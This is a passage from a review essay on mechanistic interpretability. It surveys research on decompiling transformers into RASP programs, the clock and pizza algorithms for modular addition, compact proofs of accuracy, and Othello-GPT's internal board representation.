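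They produced 86 transformers this way, with weights distributed much like those of ordinarily trained ones, and used 16 of them to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, hadn't shown a clear difference between the two. The result may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained their models, since subnetwork probing relies on gradients and the gradients in these models were unusually small. The known circuits are also imperfect, because replacing unassigned components with zeros, rather than with activations from other inputs, changed some outputs. And each network runs only one small algorithm, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how well methods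 would work on networks that do many things at once.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the same training technique to test whether one can tell which networks share a program. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers for each program and compared their activations, using a score that should be near 1 when two sets of networks run the same program. Networks with the same program scored high, while different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, and sorting and counting programs averaged only 0.01. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so comparing only their answers would hardly have distinguished them.

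### Training a network to decompile

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) tried to recover code from weights automatically. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained another transformer to output each program given its compiled weights. They based this transformer's design on a speech recognition model, which also turns one kind of data into another.

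On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its programs behaved the same as the original. Thurnherr and Riesen also report just over 30% exact matches, but on an easier test in which the decompiler received the correct code up to each point and only had to predict what came next. The gap between exact matches and matching behaviour is expected in ordinary decompilation, where different source programs can behave the same way. In one case the decompiler took the absolute value of a variable, while the original replaced negative values with 0. The variable was a count and could never be negative, so both operations gave the same result.

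This is a good result for networks compiled with Tracr, but Thurnherr and Riesen doubt that the method would work on other networks. Trained weights are dense and look nothing like compiled ones. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and even a program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person minutes to understand.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, instead designed a transformer whose internal steps become discrete during training, which makes it possible to extract readable programs afterwards. This approach does not address transformers trained in the usual way.

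### Translating a trained transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers, each on a single task such as sorting or copying. The models were small and built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They then rewrote each model as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, and simplified the program until a person could read it.

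In D-RASP, `select` gives each pair of positions a numerical score instead of marking it or not, and `aggregate` turns the scores into attention shares as a real head does. The translation relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the start, the vector at position i is t_i + p_i, where t_i stands for the token and p_i for the position. A head in the first layer scores positions i and j by combining their vectors with a matrix M of weights, and this score splits into four parts:

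(t_i + p_i)ᵀ M (t_j + p_j) = t_iᵀ M t_j + t_iᵀ M p_j + p_iᵀ M t_j + p_iᵀ M p_j.

Each part becomes a `select` in the program. The head's output likewise splits into an average over tokens and an average over positions, which become two new variables. The next layer uses these as well as the original two, and so on.

The advantage is that each part has a readable form. The first part depends only on which two tokens are involved, so one can write it as a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Rotating the residual stream would not change this table, so Huang and colleagues don't need individual slots to mean anything.

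Layer normalisation makes it impossible to separate the contributions of earlier components. Before a component reads the residual stream, a GPT-2-style model subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. Each contribution affects the standard deviation that all of them are divided by. Suppose two earlier components contributed (3, −3) and (1, −1). Normalising each separately gives (1, −1) both times, which adds up to (2, −2), but normalising their sum, (4, −4), gives (1, −1).

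Huang and colleagues assume that a model would behave almost the same if it divided by a constant instead. If the constant were 2, the example would give (2, −2) either way. They cite experiments in which other researchers fine-tuned language models to work without the varying division, with little loss in performance. They prove that if the assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program gives the same output as the transformer on every input.

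### From 16 million lines to three

The full program is far too long to read. For one of the models, which has four layers with four heads each and has to name the most frequent token in a text, it has 16,201,616 lines. The program starts with two variables, the token and the position. In the first layer, each head produces a new version of both, which makes ten variables in all. Huang and colleagues also try to split the MLP into a separate function of each variable, which doubles the number to 20. Each further layer multiplies the number by ten, so there are 2,000 variables when the last layer begins. Each head in that layer compares every variable with every other, which takes 4 million lines.

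Huang and colleagues shorten it with the same kind of interventions that circuit researchers use. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection, which replaces the connection's signal with a constant when closed. They then train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs similar to the original model's. They start with whole connections between components, then split the remaining ones into separate variables, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

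They then try to replace the remaining tables and functions with standard ones from a library, such as "the two tokens are equal" or "one position before this one". This worked for about a third of the `select` operations and a fifth of the MLP functions. A person has to work out what the rest do by looking at the numbers.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of test inputs, and they choose the shortest program that meets this threshold. A program matches the model on an input if both make the same prediction at every position where the model was trained, so one differing token in a long copy makes the whole input a mismatch. They say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. The programs they obtained matched their models on 95% of inputs on average.

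For the task of finding the most frequent token, the remaining program has three lines. It averages the tokens to get each token's share of the text, uses these shares as scores, and picks the token with the highest score. On "abac" the shares are 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c, so the answer is a. A one-layer model trained on the same task gave an equivalent program, although its full translation had only 56 lines to begin with.

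### Copying and the induction head

Another model learned to copy a list of numbers in which none appears twice. Its input might be 14, 23, 6, 9 and then a separator, after which it has to produce 14, 23, 6, 9 again. The extracted program has two main steps. The first notes at every position which token came just before:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token before it | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 |

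In the second step, the program finds the position whose recorded predecessor is the current token and copies the token at that position. For example, if the model has just written 23, the program finds the 6 that came after 23 and writes 6. One special rule makes the program start with the first number when the current token is the separator, and another ends the copy when there is nothing left to write.

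Researchers call an attention head that carries out the second step an induction head. They had already found such heads in language models, where the heads help continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Theorists had also proposed this program as the way a transformer would copy a list without repeats, and Huang and colleagues' method produced it automatically from the trained weights. Repeats cause trouble for the program because if 23 appeared twice, two positions would have it as their predecessor. None of the models trained to copy lists with frequent repeats could do so reliably on inputs longer than those in training.

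The program for nested brackets is less obvious. Here a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, and brackets may be at most four deep. The program computes each symbol's share of the text so far, including the marker at the start. Since there is always exactly one marker, dividing by its share turns the other shares back into counts. After "aab", the marker makes up 1/4 of the text, a 2/4 and b 1/4. The difference between a and b is 1/4, the same as the marker's share, so one bracket is open. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the difference is less than four times the marker's share.

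### Circuits and programs

Huang and colleagues distinguish these programs from circuits, which researchers usually find with inputs that follow one template, such as sentences of the same length with the same kind of word in each place. In the copying task, the number to copy could be anywhere in the list. A circuit that records connections between positions would link the prediction to every position, and a longer list would need a new circuit. The program finds the position whose predecessor is the current token, which works for a list of any length the model can take.

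A circuit also doesn't specify what its parts compute. It may show that one head's output matters to another, but researchers still have to work out what the first head passes on. In D-RASP, each remaining part comes with an operation, even if a person has to interpret some of the tables.

The difference shows up when Huang and colleagues retrain the same model from other random starting weights. Ten models trained to find the most frequent token had seven different graphs of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. A program doesn't specify which head does a job, so two models can be wired differently and still run the same one. Two binaries compiled from the same source can differ in a similar way. Retrained models don't always give the same program, though. The seven decompiled models for copying lists in which only pairs of neighbours are unique gave four different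 programs.

### What the failures mean

Huang and colleagues trained their models on texts of up to 50 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 150. They count a model as length-generalising if it gets at least 90% right on the longest texts. For each task, they report the model that generalised best.

| | Length-generalised | Decompiled | Did not length-generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
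| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

(A formal language is a set of strings that obey a rule, such as brackets that match. The model has to say which symbols may come next.)

The pattern fits a conjecture introduced in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues go further, arguing that models which fail to generalise don't run a short program, so there is nothing to extract. They regard this as a finding about transformers rather than a failure of the method.

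Their best evidence comes from different models trained on the same task. A two-layer model learned to copy lists without repeats, was 99% accurate on the longest ones, and could be decompiled into the program above. A four-layer model was perfect on lists of up to 50 tokens but got none of the longest ones right, and it could not be decompiled. The method can find a short program for the task, so the task doesn't explain the failure. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because the model behind the 16 million lines also had four layers with four heads each. The most likely reason is that the second copying model worked differently from the first.

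Alternatively, some models may run a program that the method can't recover. This is hard to dismiss because the method failed on five formal languages even though the models generalised well. In one of these languages, brackets are nested at most three deep. The program for a depth of four would handle it with the four changed to a three, and the model was perfect at every length tested. But the model stopped working when Huang and colleagues replaced the division in layer normalisation with a constant. Perhaps it used that division as a step in its calculation, in which case the method is like a decompiler that doesn't support one of the processor's instructions.

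Another of the five failures supports Huang and colleagues. The language consists of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0, so the model has to remember the most recent symbol other than 2. Engineers call a component that stores a value until a new one replaces it a flip-flop. According to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), the building blocks of C-RASP, a version of RASP that has accurately predicted where transformers generalise, do not include flip-flops. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model did well only because their random test strings were too easy.

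Generalising and decompiling are also less closely linked than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues trained ten models per task. They decompiled two models for a task on which none of the ten had generalised, and failed to decompile three that had generalised on another task. They also took six models that were almost perfect on texts of up to 50 tokens but poor on longer ones, and looked for programs that matched the models only up to that length. They found such programs for three of the six. So at least some models that fail to generalise do run something like a readable program on the lengths they can handle, though such a program can't explain why they fail on longer texts.

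For the other three, even short texts gave no program. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the workings of these three are complex. They also found that most models that failed the layer-normalisation test still needed many connections when they kept the original normalisation. But needing many connections doesn't prove that a model has no program. For example, a search for short programs would probably miss MD5 in Jane Street's network, because even addition is so spread out in that network. So a successful decompilation is good evidence that a model runs the extracted program, at least on inputs like those tested, but a failed one is only weak evidence that there was no program.

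All of these models are small, and each does one task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a short RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They find it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as a sign of this. But Lindner and colleagues mention a later study which found that the induction-head account needed changes before it could adequately explain how well small transformers without MLPs use earlier text.

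## Modular addition: rival accounts of a learned algorithm

Huang and colleagues' programs for copying and counting look much like ones a person might write, but training on another simple task, modular addition, has produced an algorithm that few programmers would think of. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out an algorithm from its weights. Other researchers have since repeated, disputed and refined this work, which makes it an unusually good example of what it takes to establish which algorithm a trained network runs.

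The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads a, b and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers and takes the highest-scoring one as its output. Each number is an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained the network only on modular addition, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right as well.

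A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network works with angles.

### Adding angles

With a modulus of 7, the numbers 0 to 6 can be placed evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. Then 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206 degrees. Their angles add up to 463 degrees, which is a full turn plus 103 degrees, the position of 2. This is the right answer because 5 + 4 = 9, and dropping a full turn is the same as subtracting 7.

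The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the point on the circle. Two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.87 + 0.09 ≈ 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2.

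To score a possible answer c, the network calculates the cosine of the angle between this point and c. The cosine is 1 if they coincide and smaller otherwise. The network also repeats the whole calculation at several frequencies. At frequency 2, for example, the numbers 0 to 6 go round the circle twice, so neighbours are 103 degrees apart. The network adds up the scores from all the frequencies:

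| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Only the correct answer scores 1 at both frequencies, so combining them increases its lead over the other answers. Combining frequencies matters much more with a modulus of 113, where frequency 1 alone would give the correct answer 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

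### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rise and fall in regular waves as a or b increases. Of the 56 possible frequencies for a modulus of 113, only six are noticeable in the vectors the network assigns to the numbers, and only five of these matter much in later parts of the network.

The weights that turn the neurons' outputs into scores are stronger evidence. They form a table of 113 by 512 numbers, but ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it almost exactly. When Nanda and colleagues projected the activations onto each pattern, they found multiples of cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), as the identities require, and these accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. A formula with one term per frequency accounted for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million scores.

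They also removed individual frequencies from the scores. Removing any of the five clearly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, but removing any of the other 51 did not. Keeping only the waves for the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

The simplified network performs better than the original, though the improvement is tiny in absolute terms because the original was already almost perfect. The improvement means that the original network also does something that the formula leaves out and that slightly reduces its performance.

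The explanation also helped researchers study training. The network memorised its training pairs early but did badly on all others for thousands of rounds, then suddenly improved, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues took earlier versions of the network and measured the loss of each when it used only the five frequencies. This loss began to fall well before the network improved on new pairs. The algorithm had therefore formed gradually, and the sudden improvement came while training was removing the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this kind of measurement more completely in any other setting. They also report that a later theory, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, correctly predicted new variants of grokking.

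### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the clock and shows that very similar networks can use a different one. The clock has to multiply a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. An attention head can do this because it multiplies what it copies by a share, and both can depend on the input numbers. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and held the shares constant in some of them, so the heads could only add the two numbers' vectors.

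These networks still placed the numbers on circles and learned to add, but they used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm, which starts from the point halfway between a and b. The table shows four pairs whose sum is 2 modulo 7. Directions are given in sevenths of a turn, so the number 1 is in direction 1.

| Pair | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, 4 | 3, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the midpoint | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
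| Direction doubled | 2 | 2 | 9, the same as 2 | 9, the same as 2 |
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

All four midpoints are on one line through the centre, and doubling their angle gives the answer whichever side of the centre they are on. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza. A network can double an angle without multiplying a by b, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t, and two neurons can compute an absolute value using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

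The last row of the table shows the weakness of this method. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, where the slices meet. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint exactly at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The pizza's score for c is therefore the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

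|cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z),

where x, y and z are the angles of a, b and c.

If a network uses the pizza algorithm, its score for the correct answer should therefore depend on the difference between a and b. To test this, Zhong and colleagues measured how much that score varied among pairs with the same difference, averaged the result over all differences, and divided it by the variation over all pairs. The ratio is near 0 if the difference explains all of the variation and near 1 if it explains none. It was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

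Another test is to nudge the vector for a or b and compare the effects on a score. In the pizza, only the midpoint matters, so the same nudge has the same effect on either vector. In the clock, the effect of moving a depends on where b is, and the two effects usually differ. Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity of the effects as 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the other. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75%. With that one circle, the network got 33% of the answers right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as one would expect if it normally combines several pizzas that each work where others fail.

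They then varied a setting that mixes constant and ordinary attention. As attention became more flexible, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed more flexible attention to switch. A modest change in a network's design can thus change which algorithm it learns, even though both versions get every answer right.

The two algorithms don't cover every case. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had their numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of the transformers with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

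### What the neurons contribute

Neither account explained how the neurons compute their outputs from their inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Nanda and Zhong had described the neurons' inputs and outputs but had established the connection between them by running the network on every input, which is like documenting a function by listing all its results.

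Yip and colleagues examined networks with constant attention. Almost every neuron works at one main frequency and responds most strongly when the midpoint is in a particular direction. They describe this direction by an angle φ, called the neuron's phase. The neuron then adds a wave to the scores, and that wave is shifted by almost exactly 2φ. If s is half of x + y, the neurons of one frequency together compute roughly

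the sum over neurons of ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(z + 2φ).

The neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral, the area under a curve, equal to exactly ⅔ cos(x + y − z). The real network has finitely many neurons, so its sum approximates this area with one rectangle per neuron. For the correct answer, the exact area is ⅔, or about 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give an estimate between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on how their phases line up with the input, and sixteen would give one between 0.65 and 0.69. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, 512 neurons share four frequencies, and the estimates are off by 3% to 5% on average.

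The parts of Yip and colleagues' network carry out the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula fits its final scores better, explaining 98% of the variation against 86%. Someone who looked only at the outputs would probably name the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues found that the scores fit the clock formula better because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. Numbers that are opposite each other on the original circle are close together on a circle with twice the frequency, so this second response helps most where the pizza algorithm is weakest. It evens out the scores until they look like those of the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had found the same correction in their own network, but judged that it played little part in the predictions.

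The clean version of this account doesn't fit every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different starting points, and 100 of them had neurons that all read and wrote at the same main frequency. Only 54 of those 100 had phases that were roughly evenly spread.

### "Fully" reverse-engineered

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied whether wording like this is justified. They compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, using three levels of evidence. The lowest is evidence that two things occur together, and the next is evidence that changing one changes the other. The highest concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They also put claims to have found the one true mechanism at this level.

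Joshi and colleagues find that the wording of about half of the claims they examined could lead readers to think the method establishes more than it can. One unnamed paper used ablation and weight analysis and described the result as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. Their account of this paper closely matches the modular addition work. They place its claims one or two levels above its evidence, but add that several groups have replicated the findings. They attribute the gap to habits of language in the field and say that different kinds of evidence, a tightly constrained mathematical task and testable predictions all reduce the risk of misreading.

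The overall figure of 53.5% is rough, because language models rated the claims and their ratings of claim strength agreed only moderately. Treating some common phrases more leniently lowers the figure to 47%. In this case, though, the problem went beyond habitual wording, because researchers used the word "fully" before they had explained how the neurons combine the two numbers, which is an important part of the algorithm.

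### Grading an explanation by proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. It turns an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, with a proof that the network's true accuracy is at least that number. Two such programs need no explanation. One always returns 0%, which is correct but uninformative. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a figure close to the true accuracy with much less calculation than running every input.

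This partly answers the question of how much shorter than the network a useful description must be. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a measure of accuracy and simplicity together, because vague explanations weaken the guarantee and complicated ones lengthen the proof.

Gross and colleagues tried it on transformers with one attention head and no neurons, which take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are nearly 17 million possible inputs. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

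| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on the fact that attention averages its inputs. If the network is correct on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be correct on the original input. The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number, which lets one treat every sufficiently small number as if it were the worst case among them.

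Anything the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee. An ordinary ablation might use a part's average value, but a proof has to allow for the most harmful value an unexplained part could have. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1.5 points and two unexplained parts each change this lead by up to 1 point, but always in opposite directions. The network is never wrong, but a researcher who doesn't know that the parts offset each other has to allow for a loss of 2 points, and so can't prove that the network gets any answer right.

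Yip and colleagues used a similar proof to check their account of the neurons in modular addition. They bounded the error of the rectangle approximation in time proportional to the number of neurons, without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something, but theirs were loose, at 48% to 70% when the true errors were 3% to 5%. The bounds also apply only to how well the neurons approximate the integral, so they don't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

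### Shuffles

Proofs were more decisive in a dispute about a harder task. Adding modulo 113 combines two rotations into one. Many other operations have a similar structure, which mathematicians call a group. For example, five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another always amounts to a single shuffle. Researchers trained small networks to name that single shuffle and proposed two different explanations of how the networks do it.

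*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes two rival accounts of networks that learn to combine shuffles of five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in 2023 that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix and multiply the matrices, just as the clock algorithm turns numbers into rotations and combines them. Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron responds to a simple fact about the result. For example, a neuron might be inactive if the combined shuffle moves card 1 to place 3, which 24 of the 120 shuffles do, and otherwise become active and favour the other 96. With enough neurons, a single shuffle has the most support.

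Wu and colleagues found that both earlier accounts had identified real features of the network. With four cards, one can extract the corners of a tetrahedron from the weights. Each shuffle turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places exactly as the cards do. A matrix describes this movement, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. Several shuffles send a given corner to the same place, so a neuron can respond to all of them alike, as Stander and colleagues had said. Five cards need a four-dimensional shape with five corners, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners.

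The combined account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw networks learn one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another set of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the rarer set needs at least ten points instead of five, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. They used their own account to build an idealised version of each network. In this version, symmetry makes the correct answer's score lead by the same amount for every pair of shuffles, so checking one pair is enough. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones, and counted the pairs for which that difference was too small to change the answer. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to try all 14,400 pairs.

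The proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the networks with no guarantee and found that many departed from the explanation, for instance because neurons for some pairs of corners were missing. Through the failed proofs, they had found networks that they didn't understand, even though all of these networks had the properties that the earlier researchers had described.

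A proof based on Stander and colleagues' account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Wu and colleagues don't think this refutes the account, because whoever turns an informal explanation into a proof may make more pessimistic assumptions than necessary. But the result does show that the earlier evidence settled little. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions on the network, and Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network where the account could not be true.

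### What a guarantee costs

Olah hoped that people could learn what a network does on every input by reading its weights, and compact proofs are the closest anyone in these studies has come to that. The gains so far are modest. All 14,400 pairs of shuffles can easily be checked directly, and the proof reduced the computation by only about a factor of three. On the four-number task, proofs reduced it by a factor of millions, but the ones that used less computation guaranteed a considerably lower accuracy.

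This is likely to be harder in larger networks. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors grow quickly if they are assumed to combine in the worst possible way. The attention scores in their transformers come from multiplying several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens.

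A proof of accuracy also requires an exact definition of a correct answer. Addition and shuffling have one, but many of the tasks people give language models do not.

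## Stored values in activations: a board game and variable assignment

A network that adds modulo 113 reads two numbers and gives one answer, so it has little to keep track of. Many ordinary programs keep track of much more. A chess program, for example, stores the position in memory and updates it after every move, and several parts of the program read it. Olah's table compares a network's activations with this kind of stored state. To test the comparison, researchers need a task with a state that they can calculate but that never appears in the network's input.

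### A game recorded only as moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, so a reader has to work through all the captures so far to find out a disc's current colour.

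Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict a legal next move, and nothing in its training described the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a version trained after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves.

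They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three options and picks the option with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small network with a hidden layer. The table gives each probe's error rate in the layer where it did best.

| | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
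|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important comparison because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. A powerful probe might compute the board from that information and appear to have found it in the activations. The nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, which suggests that most of the computation happened in Othello-GPT rather than in the probe.

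### Editing the board

To check whether Othello-GPT uses the information that a probe finds, Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its calculation and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so if the network uses the board state that the probe finds, its predictions should fit the edited board.

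If five moves were legal on the edited board, Li and colleagues took the network's top five predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit, because it was predicting moves for the original board, and 0.12 with it. Edits that produced boards no legal game can reach worked at least as well, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards never appeared in training, so the network must have been combining the edited square with the rest of the board.

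The edit had to cover several layers. If it changed only one, the next layer could partly restore the original disc using activations that the edit hadn't changed. In an ordinary program, a value overwritten with a debugger usually stays overwritten until the program changes it.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Because the linear probes performed poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, whereas the earlier probes had been trained to predict whether it was black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

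To see why the labels matter so much, suppose one activation, m, is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another, t, is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's.

| Disc | Turn | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "black" needs weights p and q and a constant c that make pm + qt + c positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. Adding the first two rows gives 2c, so c must be positive. Adding the last two also gives 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, even though m and t together determine the colour. A nonlinear probe can, because it can calculate the equivalent of m times t.

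The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream, and the network treated the disc there as belonging to the current player. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as many as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction made the network treat an occupied square as empty, with 0.02 errors.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They found that these models also learned the board layout, with very similar features.

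### How the network fills in the board

A programmer would store the board once and update it after each move. A transformer can't easily do this, because each update would need at least one layer after the layer that computed the previous board. A game can have 60 moves and Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to work out the board again from the list of moves at every position in the transcript.

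Nanda and colleagues could explain the easiest part of this, which is how the network tracks empty squares. A square stops being empty when somebody plays there and never becomes empty again, so the network only has to collect the moves so far. Attention heads in the first layer do this. A probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 77% accuracy before these heads act and 99% afterwards. Some of the heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

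The colours are harder to work out. Researchers who later examined individual neurons argued that Othello-GPT uses a large collection of local rules. For example, one neuron becomes active when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because the player who has just moved is now the opponent. This is a good guess, but two occupied squares don't guarantee a capture along that row, and later layers correct the guess when it is wrong. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers found no sign that the network also has a more general method, but they couldn't rule it out.

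If they are right, the comparison with software holds better for this network's state than for its code. An engineer who found the board in a program's memory would expect a short routine that updates it, but this network may use hundreds of special cases instead.

The network may also have a way to predict legal moves without using the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the board does influence them.

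### Following a variable

Othello-GPT's state has a fixed layout of 64 squares. Programs also let a programmer choose a name and attach a value to it, as in

```
a = 1
b = a
print b
```

To find the value of `b` after `a = 1` and `b = a`, an interpreter for a language like Python stores 1 under the name `a`, makes `b` refer to the same value, and then looks up `b`. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer to answer questions like this. Each program has 16 assignments and a final query. Up to four assignments lead from the query to a number, and the others don't affect the answer.

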